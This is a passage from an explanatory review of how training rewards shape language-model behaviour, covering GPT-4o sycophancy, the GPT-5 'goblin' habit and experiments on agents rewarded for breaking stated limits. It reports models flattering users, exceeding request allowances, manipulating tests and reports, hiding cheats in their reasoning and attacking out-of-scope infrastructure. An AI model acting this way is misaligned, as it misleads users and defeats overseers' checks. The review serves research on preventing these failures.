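The same paper tested public preference models on questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more samples increased sycophancy on questions where the preference model scored agreement higher and reduced it where the model scored correction higher, as the covariance rule predicts.

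Preference models can also switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user suggests it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five of them did this after ranking the correct answer first. The rate ranged from 22% to 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 25% to 87% on multiple-choice arithmetic. Of two models in the same series, the one with 8 billion parameters switched on 25% of the arithmetic questions and the one with 0.6 billion on 60%.

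A main reward based on preferences could therefore discourage sycophancy on average but still favour it on many prompts. If a reward that slightly favours agreement were added, agreement would first start to earn the higher total reward on prompts where the main reward scores correction only slightly above it.

Memory may have made the problem worse. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain, but evaluations that leave out stored memories may underestimate a model's sycophancy.

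### A written rule without a test

The behaviour already broke OpenAI's written rules. The April 11 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which tells the assistant not to change its position merely to agree with the user, and to give constructive criticism when asked. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku without the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. An answer that only praises the poem counts as a violation because it doesn't mention the missing pattern.

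OpenAI could have turned examples like this into a launch test, but it says it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its standard tests included mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

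A general test of answer quality might not have caught the problem, especially if a language model did the grading. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion, making the answers more flattering. Three commercial language models, including GPT-4o, preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. Four open preference models chose the flattering version about as often as people did.

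Even a sycophancy test can miss sycophancy if its prompts differ too much from the conversations in which users approved of flattery. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored little or no worse on existing sycophancy tests than before training.

### User approval counted again at launch

OpenAI ran an A/B test before the release, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off.

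Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and its testers' judgment. It launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

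The A/B test used in the launch decision was a poor check on the new reward because its metrics also included users' thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on that measure, whether it earns them through better answers or flattery.

Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained on heart reactions, the predicted rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the later change in users' reactions. Han and colleagues recommend using such predictions to decide on launches, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

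### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases. It kept user ratings as a training signal but said it would revise how it used feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction.

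To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and made those scores part of the reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The card does not specify whether the grader used for testing was independent of the one used in training. If both missed the same kinds of sycophancy, the scores would overstate the improvement.

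Shapira and colleagues derive how large a penalty on agreement would have to be. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a user's false belief is

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}]}\right)$$

where the averages are over the reference model's answers. In the business-plan example, this gives a penalty of 0.1 for the final mix of rewards, which would return the flattering share from 73% to the reference model's 50%. Making the model more candid than the reference would take a larger penalty. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the paper did not test the penalty in training.

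In October 2025, OpenAI published further safety evaluations for an updated GPT-5, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it responds to distress. By then some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

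## The goblin habit in GPT-5 models: a style reward that spread beyond its purpose

On April 29, 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one optional style of conversation, but it had also appeared in conversations where that reward never applied. Unlike the flattery in GPT-4o a year earlier, which broke a written rule, this habit seems not to have been covered by any rule.

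### How OpenAI traced the word to one personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, and it didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

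GPT-5.4 used the words even more often, which prompted a second investigation. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, had a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

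OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread "goblin" more evenly. But the uneven use alone doesn't show that training was the cause. A prompt that asks for whimsy may lead any model to mention goblins sometimes, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training because the word seemed to become more common with each new model.

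People outside OpenAI could see the rise but not its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Arena had found GPT models using more creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction discouraged them. The post also reports some small tests, such as asking GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G. The model answered "giraffe" every time, and the post concludes that reinforcement learning probably did not cause the habit. But the goblins usually appeared in metaphors, and a one-word answer leaves no room for one.

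### Comparing outputs with and without the word

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In this invented example, three rewards score four answers to one task:

| Answer | Creature word | Correctness | Helpfulness | Nerdy style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
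| 2 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | No | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average with word minus average without | | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |

The last row gives each reward's uplift. If $p$ is the share of answers with the word and $u_k$ is the uplift under reward $k$, then

$$\text{Cov}(f,r_k)=p(1-p)\,u_k$$

where $f$ is 1 for answers with the word and 0 for the rest. By the covariance rule, the sign of the uplift is therefore the direction in which that reward pushes the word's frequency. Comparing answers within a task removes differences between tasks, such as some being easier or more suited to fantasy. Calculating the uplift separately for each reward shows which of them favours the word, which the total reward would hide.

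One reward stood out in OpenAI's audit. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality had a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets.

That percentage is the share of datasets with positive uplift, and it doesn't measure how large the uplift was. OpenAI published neither the average uplift nor the reward's weight, so the audit doesn't show how strongly the reward encouraged goblins. OpenAI also didn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets were independent, a reward with no real tendency to favor goblins would show positive uplift in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. A coincidence is unlikely because the concentration of goblins under the Nerdy prompt had already suggested the same source. Without that earlier finding, the result would be weak evidence if OpenAI had searched through dozens of rewards for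 the most suspicious one.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of whatever tends to accompany it. Answers with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test this. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels much of the effect that rewriting has on the score.

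Training promotes any feature that goes along with a higher reward, so goblins could be expected to multiply whether the reward favoured the word itself or playfulness in general. The difference matters more for fixing the habit, because if the reward favoured playfulness in general, penalising one word could leave other whimsical words to take its place. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, which suggests that the reward wasn't tied to a single word.

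The audit also doesn't explain where the word came from, since a reward can only promote what the model already writes. The blogger Ace Linguist, in *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), searched old chats and found "gremlin" in a November 2024 conversation with GPT-4o and "goblin" in a chat from March 2025. One person's chat history is weak evidence, but it fits OpenAI's remark that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist suspects that the words came from Tumblr, a blogging site where people call themselves goblins and gremlins.

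### From one system prompt to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it should have had no direct effect on other conversations. To test for transfer, OpenAI tracked the two words during training, with and without that prompt. The rates with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means that training raised its log-odds by about the same amount in both conditions, which is what would happen if training had changed something the network uses in both.

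OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" transfer. The cautious wording is right, because some other part of training could have raised both rates together. Ruling this out would require a second training run without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI did not report one.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the habit of mentioning goblins spreads in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on demonstrations that all mentioned goblins. They trained each copy under a single system prompt, then tested it under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. The smaller model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under the others, and the larger model in 60% and 51%.

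Training with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt gave a very different result. The mention rate afterward was about 62 percentage points higher with that sentence than with other prompts, so very little of the habit had spread.

Training history could change this. The table shows results averaged over three training prompts. In the first stage of the two-stage version, the model learned the habit without a system prompt.

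| Goblin training | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68% was already present after the first stage, and the second stage added about 22 points. When used alone, though, the second stage left the rate elsewhere at only 0.4%.

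Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to a default persona that influences the model's answers under every prompt. They averaged the network's internal activations under each prompt and measured the distance from the average with no system prompt. The further away a training prompt was, the less the behaviour tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in the smaller model. They also restored the activations from before fine-tuning, one layer at a time. In models where the goblin habit had stayed local, restoring them at the system prompt's tokens reduced it. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant", the reduction came from restoring them at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation.

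GPT-4o's successors may have resembled the two-stage case, since goblins appeared in ordinary chats before GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, with a goblin in every example, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from a reward. Their findings do not contradict OpenAI's, since even 0.4% could be a large proportional increase if the untrained model almost never used the word.

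A separate experiment in the same paper did use reinforcement learning. Its coding reward was flawed because models could earn it by supplying their own test function. The training prompt described an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated on 50% of problems with that prompt, 42% with no system prompt and 54% with a prompt that told it not to cheat.

Rewarding one part of an output can also change another part. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories, using a preference model that scored only the finished story. The share of the model's private reasoning that named the source of the prompts, an online forum, still rose from 1% to 59%.

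### From rewarded outputs to demonstrations

Reusing rewarded outputs as demonstrations could also spread the habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs mention a goblin, and the style reward makes those outputs twice as likely as others to be kept as demonstrations. About 2% of the demonstrations then mention one. If the next model reproduces that frequency and the process repeats, the rate reaches about 7.5% after three rounds. Removing the reward at that point stops the growth but doesn't lower the rate, because the supervised loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its examples. To lower the rate, developers have to change the data or train against the habit.

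By then, the demonstrations include the style the reward favored, and nothing marks where it came from. The reused examples may also no longer have been limited to one personality, although OpenAI doesn't say which system prompts accompanied them. If many had a general prompt or none, they would have resembled the training that spread the goblin habit furthest in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The reused data could then have contributed more to the spread than the reward did directly.

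OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. The filtering required some judgment, because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses.

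This shows that the habit could continue after the personality it came from was gone. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations alone sustained it, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. The reward, the reused outputs or both could have kept the habit going.

With GPT-5.5 already trained, OpenAI added a rule to the model's prompt in Codex. Willison (2026) quotes the rule, which told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. The rule changed the model's output but not its weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the rule for users who want the goblin references.

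### A small reward with nothing against it

According to OpenAI's post, the Nerdy reward tended to rank answers with goblins higher. The post mentions no signal that ranked them lower, so the channels don't appear to have conflicted during training. Even a small reward can win when no other reward opposes it. Suppose the Nerdy reward scores an answer with a goblin 0.2 higher than one without, at $\beta=0.1$, and no other reward distinguishes them. The log-odds formula multiplies the odds of a goblin by 7.4, so a word that appeared in one answer per thousand would appear in about seven. If a second reward scored the same answer 0.3 lower, the word would become rarer than before training.

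*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a trait passing to a model through a small part of its reward. Two judge models with different animal preferences scored a model's outputs of numbers or syllables. The researchers split the reward into a part common to both judges and a part reflecting their difference. The second part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but in both settings where they removed it, the preference no longer passed to the trained model.

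Baldo and colleagues studied a case in which another signal did oppose a rewarded habit. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling patients. In the first run, the only reward came from a preference model based on psychologists' judgments, and the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% over 200 steps. In a second run, another language model read a sample of outputs every five steps and described habits that the preference model seemed to be rewarding. A judge then deducted 0.5 from a reply's reward for each of these habits it contained. "Okay" spread as it had before until a penalty that covered it took effect.

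The most common habits persisted at low rates, while several rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. Average quality on an outside counselling benchmark was 3.80 at the end of training with penalties, against 3.37 without them. Correcting the preference model worked less well. The team added about 15,000 comparisons that marked down the habits it had found, then trained a new policy with the corrected model. Quality still declined late in training, this time mostly because of different habits.

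Zhao and colleagues used an opposing training signal that doesn't require anyone to identify the habit. While training the goblin habit under the "helpful assistant" prompt, they added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5% in the smaller model and from 51% to 6% in the larger one, but did not fall under the training prompt. A similar penalty could have kept goblins within the Nerdy personality, though it would also have held back any improvements developers wanted in ordinary conversations.

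Developers can penalize a specific habit only after someone notices it. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that people noticed the goblin habit only because it involved a single noun that a text search can find. A change in formatting, or in how often a model calls a tool, would be harder to notice. Baldo and colleagues' method did detect some habits not tied to a particular word, such as packing several questions into one reply, but only after they had appeared in the sampled outputs.

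## Stated limits against a task reward: an experiment with agents

No written rule seems to have opposed the goblin habit while it grew. In Shen's experiments, published in November 2026, by contrast, every prompt stated a limit, and breaking it increased the task reward. Training on that reward alone taught a small model to break the limits in most attempts. When Shen also subtracted a penalty for violations from the reward, most violations disappeared.

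### Proving that a violation pays

In one family of tasks, an agent has a list of computing jobs to finish before a deadline. It can run them locally or send requests to an external service through an application programming interface (API), and the task text limits how many requests it may make in total. The service still accepts requests beyond that limit, so the agent can finish more jobs by exceeding it.

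To state Shen's two conditions for a conflict exactly, let $V(\tau)$ be the task reward of a run $\tau$, measured from a fixed baseline, and let $C$ be the set of runs that respect the limit. Some run in $C$ must achieve the task's basic goal with a reward of at least zero, and the best violating run must beat the best compliant one:

$$V_c^*=\max_{\tau\in C}V(\tau)\;<\;V_s^*=\max_{\tau\notin C}V(\tau)$$

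A model that maximises reward will therefore break the limit, however well it could have worked within it.

One reference run through the agent's own tools is enough to prove the first condition. The second is harder, because nobody can try every compliant run. Shen instead calculates a ceiling $U$ that no compliant run can exceed. For some tasks a finite search finds it. For the API tasks, Shen solves an easier version of the problem, which ignores the order in which jobs depend on each other and the capacity of each account but keeps the deadline and the total allowance. Dropping constraints can only raise the best possible score, so the true compliant optimum can't be above this ceiling. A single violating run $\tau_s$ that scores higher then proves the conflict:

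$$V_c^*\le U<V(\tau_s)\le V_s^*$$

In a billing task, for example, the best compliant run earns 0.87, while a run that combines unauthorised requests with an outdated test report earns 0.91.

The main measurement uses the same ceiling, $U$. An attempt that breaks a limit counts as a profitable violation if it scores above $U$, and only as a violation otherwise.

Shen built more than 800 tasks from eight such mechanisms. A program sets the rules and rewards, and a language model then writes the task text and tools around them, using passages from a text collection for variety. Each task cost about two cents to produce.

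### How large the penalty has to be

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B using GRPO and applied a penalty of $\lambda=1$ to any run whose history contained a violation, even if the agent later corrected it. The model saw no demonstrations of compliant strategies, whether or not it was trained with the penalty.

The penalty leaves the reward of every compliant run unchanged and lowers that of every violating run by $\lambda$. The best compliant run therefore becomes the best run overall when $V_c^*>V_s^*-\lambda$, or

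$$\lambda>V_s^*-V_c^*$$

In the billing task, this gap is at least 0.04. Shen reports task rewards between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed the penalty of 1.

This threshold concerns the best possible runs, but a model learns from the runs it produces. By the covariance rule, an idealised policy becomes more likely to violate the limit if its violating runs earn, on average, over $\lambda$ more than its compliant ones. Suppose violating runs in the billing task averaged 0.8, compliant runs averaged 0.5, and no run could earn more than 0.91. A penalty of 0.1 would make compliance the best strategy, but violations would still become more common at first because the average difference is 0.3. A penalty of 1 exceeds both the threshold and the average difference.

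With GRPO, a penalty this large also tends to make the model learn to comply with the limit before it learns to improve its output. If half the attempts in a group break the limit, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the task reward's might be 0.1, so the penalty largely determines the advantages. Once every attempt complies, the penalty is zero for all of them and only the task reward affects the advantages.

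Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied rules that don't affect whether an agent succeeds, such as checking a precondition before acting. If the best run that breaks the rules gets the same task reward as the best run that follows them, any penalty is enough to favour compliance. Without a penalty, their agents solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, penalising harmful commands and crediting compliant actions reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was low both with the penalty (10%) and without it (12%), so this tests harm reduction in an agent that rarely succeeds. When Li and Shi kept the penalty but removed the task reward, success fell to zero in every run, because the safest policy was to do nothing.

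### Changing only the permission

A model that makes few external requests may be following the limit, or it may have become cautious in general. To tell these apart, Shen gave the model pairs of API tasks with the same jobs, tools, deadline and scoring, but different request limits. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts, two on each of 24 tasks. Verified work is the value of the jobs completed.

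| Allowance and measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight: any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tight: profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight: verified work | .675 | .908 | .689 |
| Wide: lawful use beyond the tight limit | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Wide: verified work | .834 | .999 | .965 |

The model trained with the penalty used the extra permission when it had it, so it was not merely cautious. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests under the tight allowance and 17 under the wide one. Its verified work rose from .708 to 1.000, and it committed no violations in either run.

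Under the tight allowance, the penalised model did only slightly more work than the untrained model and much less than the model trained on the task reward alone. But the task-reward model broke the limit in three-quarters of its attempts, so much of its extra work probably depended on requests it was not allowed to make. The penalised model's gain in ability shows mainly under the wide allowance.

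The zero in the table counts only profitable violations. Four of the 48 attempts still broke the limit, but earned no more than a compliant run could. If the attempts were independent, finding no profitable violations in 48 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A larger test on 24 new tasks used three restrictive allowances and two wordings of the rule. Out of 288 attempts, the untrained model made 10 profitable violations, the model trained on the task reward alone made 135, and the penalised model made one.

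In that test, the written limit still had some effect after task-only training. The model trained that way broke a total ban much less often than it exceeded a partial allowance. When the allowance was zero, it made profitable violations in only 2 of 48 attempts, compared with 38 when the allowance was tight but not zero. Its verified work under the ban was .332, close to the untrained model's .302, so it can't have gained much from forbidden requests. Rewording the ban raised its profitable violations from 2 to 10.

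Shen also replaced the shared allowance with a separate one for each account, a rule that had not appeared in training. The penalised model made profitable violations in 3 of 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the untrained model and 75 for the model trained only on the task reward. But the penalised model committed a violation, profitable or not, in 15 attempts, so it followed the unfamiliar rule less reliably than the familiar one.

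### How few conflict tasks are enough

Training data usually contains many tasks where breaking a rule brings no advantage. To test whether these tasks keep a model from learning to break rules, Shen mixed conflict tasks with ordinary versions that had wider permissions, and trained on the task reward alone. The table shows the share of attempts with profitable violations on API tasks and on Allocation tasks, a second family in which the agent divides resources among time periods under a cumulative cap.

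| Training | API | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% conflict tasks, matched amount of training | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 100% conflict tasks, matched amount of training | 81.3% | 37.5% |
| 25% conflict tasks, after 128 updates | 97.9% | 83.3% |

Further training on the same proportion of conflict tasks produced violations in nearly every API attempt, although the mixture had looked like a good defence at the matched point. At that point it had also preserved ability, with verified work of .999 on API tasks with wide permission.

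The covariance rule suggests why diluting the conflict tasks with ordinary ones slows the spread of violations without reversing it. The reward on the ordinary tasks does not discourage exceeding a limit. It may even encourage it, because using more resources is allowed there and earns more reward.

The number of conflict tasks may matter more than their share. The 128-update run on the mixture used 256 different tasks, about a quarter of which (64) were conflict tasks. The model trained only on conflict tasks had also seen 64 at the matched point. So the mixture reached a higher violation rate after about the same number of conflict tasks, plus the ordinary ones.

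Training also produced violations on tasks where Shen had observed none. The untrained model had complied in all four attempts at each of nine API tasks. After task-only training, it made profitable violations in 32 of 36 attempts at those tasks. Four compliant attempts don't show that the untrained model would always comply, but a developer who checked each task four times before training would have seen no violations.

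### Repairing a model that already violates

Adding the penalty later was much less effective. Shen took a model that had already learned from the task reward to break the limit, and continued training it either with the task reward alone or with the penalty added. Under restricted permission, the model broke the limit in 92% of API attempts with the task reward alone and 71% with the penalty. On Allocation, the figures were 90% and 65%. Under wide permission, verified work was almost unchanged on API tasks and rose from .661 to .767 on Allocation.

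GRPO compares each attempt with others in its group, which may explain part of the difficulty. If 92% of attempts violate the limit and each group contains eight attempts, about half the groups will contain only violations. In those groups the penalty cancels out because every attempt receives it. Li and Shi addressed this by adding a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour early in training, so that GRPO had compliant attempts to compare with the violations.

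### Transfer to workflows with different rules

Shen then tested the models trained on API and Allocation tasks in workflows where the rules change partway through. In one, the agent processes data and prepares a release with a passing test report. The owner changes the validation rule but not the release, so the report is out of date, and later replaces the conditions for approval. The agent must get a new report and a new approval before publishing. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent finished the task without any violation.

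| Workflow | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence rules | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| The same rules, in financial settlement | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| The same rules, in public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| Changing evidence rules and vendor permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |

The penalty helped in all four workflows, though only modestly in the last two. In the first two, training on the task reward alone made the model less compliant than it was before training, even though its training data did not include those workflows.

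Few of these violations increased the task reward. In the first workflow, the model trained on the task reward alone committed violations in 30 of 64 attempts, but gained reward from them in only 6. The penalised model may therefore have learned a general habit of checking which rules currently apply. That habit is useful, but it differs from resisting a reward for breaking the rules.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Shen trained models only on Validation, a family of tasks about repairing software and certifying the result, and tested them on new Allocation tasks. The untrained model committed profitable violations in 32% of attempts. The rate was 45% after training on the task reward alone and 27% after training with the penalty, so most of the gap between the two trained models came from the increase under the task reward alone. Counting all violations, the penalised and untrained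 models each had 39 in 62 attempts.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that compliance learned in this way is conditional, because the model learns only to weigh the penalty against the gain and will violate the norm wherever the gain is larger. Deployed agents, it adds, mostly act where nobody is scoring them and sometimes face gains larger than any penalty in training. It concludes that developers should remove the most serious violations from the agent's options. Shen's threshold has the same form. The transfer results show that learned compliance can extend to new tasks, but Shen didn't test the case this argument is about, where a violation would gain far more than it did in training.

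### Why rising output can hide the problem

Developers usually look for reward hacking by checking whether the score reflects real work. That check would have worked on Validation tasks, where the model learned from task-only training to get high scores by manipulating the tests or reports. Under restricted permission, violations rose from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48 after this training. Even with wider permission, the amount of software actually repaired fell from .926 to .208.

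On API tasks, the same check would have reassured a developer, because the reward measured useful output accurately and verified work rose under both tight and wide allowances. In the workflows with changing evidence rules, the quality of the work did not distinguish the models, because they all completed it in full and differed only in whether they had valid approval.

Finding such violations requires a record of what the agent did and what it was allowed to do at the time, because the final state can look correct even after a violation. For example, an agent can publish with an outdated report and renew it afterwards, or billing credits can reduce the invoice for excess requests without authorising them. Shen's checks therefore use the whole history. A paired test with a tighter allowance can also reveal that an increase in output depends on ignoring the limit, provided that the developers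 think to vary that permission.

### Where the evidence is limited

Shen selected tasks that reward violations, so these rates don't show how often ordinary training data does. The experiments start from one small model and compare one trained policy per condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Shen suggests that stronger models might start with fewer violations but learn subtler ones. Shen didn't have the computing resources to test this.

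The penalty also needs a program that can recognise violations. A program can easily count requests, but it has no equivalent check for a rule such as "avoid unreasonable risks". Li and Shi warn that if a trained judge checks compliance instead, the agent can learn to fool it.

Zhao and colleagues found a partial alternative in the coding experiment described in the account of the goblin habit. A form of regularisation, which limits how training can change the model, suppressed cheating without needing to detect it and kept the gains in accuracy. Strengthening the ordinary KL penalty also reduced cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, so its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before training.

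### Other tests of a prohibition against a reward

Instructions have some effect on models that have finished training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in games with deliberate loopholes, and all five cheated less when the prompt explicitly forbade it, though none stopped completely. The experiments below kept the prohibition in the prompt while reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

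*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 paper by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports results from the UK AI Security Institute for four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The system prompt described three ways to make failing code pass its tests and asked the model not to use them. The models still learned to cheat at most of the KL penalty strengths tested. The researchers also trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six versions of the prompt, which ranged from requesting cheating to condemning it. The model learned to cheat under all six, and did so soonest when the prompt asked for it.

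Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found the same pattern in four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Prohibitions delayed cheating and modestly reduced it. Unlike Shen's tasks, these were so hard that the models almost never solved one honestly, so cheating was nearly their only way to earn the reward for passing. Correct solutions existed, which technically met Shen's first condition, but they gave these models little practical alternative to cheating.

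Hu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before submitting code. The table shows how often this reasoning openly described the cheat when a model cheated.

| Model | Exploits described, no instruction | Cheating forbidden | Forbidden and called a sign of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 59.3% |
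| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

For the smaller Qwen model, the prohibition changed what the model disclosed in its reasoning far more than it changed how it cheated. The model still identified the exploits correctly in factual questions, but it often described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. This effect was not general. The larger Qwen model concealed its cheating without any prohibition, and Gemma usually admitted it.

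*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on arithmetic puzzles in which it could either find the answer or edit the files that checked it. The model had already learned some cheating from demonstrations. Adding a prohibition to the prompt during reinforcement learning prevented most of the cheating, keeping the rate below 20%, but the model also did worse at solving the puzzles honestly. Its honest success rate settled near 40% with a mild prohibition and fell to zero with a stricter one.

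The results may differ because the prompts in the other two studies explained the exploits while forbidding them. The models would then have kept sampling the exploits, which let the reward reinforce them. Khalifa and colleagues' prohibition may have made cheating rare enough early on that it earned little reward. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the loss of honest success.

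Penalties worked better in the same experiment. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0 and a cheat earned $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three values reduced cheating, and larger values reduced it more, while honest success continued to improve. By Shen's threshold, any positive $p$ would be enough to remove the incentive to cheat on a puzzle the model can solve, because an honest solution and an unpenalised cheat earn the same. But on a puzzle it can't solve, cheating still earns more than failing at all three values, although a penalty of 1 would remove that incentive.

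Evidence from larger models suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a broader preference for whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to convince copies of each version that the grader favored one coding style and the user or OpenAI's leadership favored another. Later versions chose the grader's preferred style more often. In a separate example, a user asked a late version of a model for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

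Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. The instructions for a later simulated security test said that targets outside the evaluation were out of scope. The model described outside infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

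## Verifier rewards applied after demonstrations and safety training

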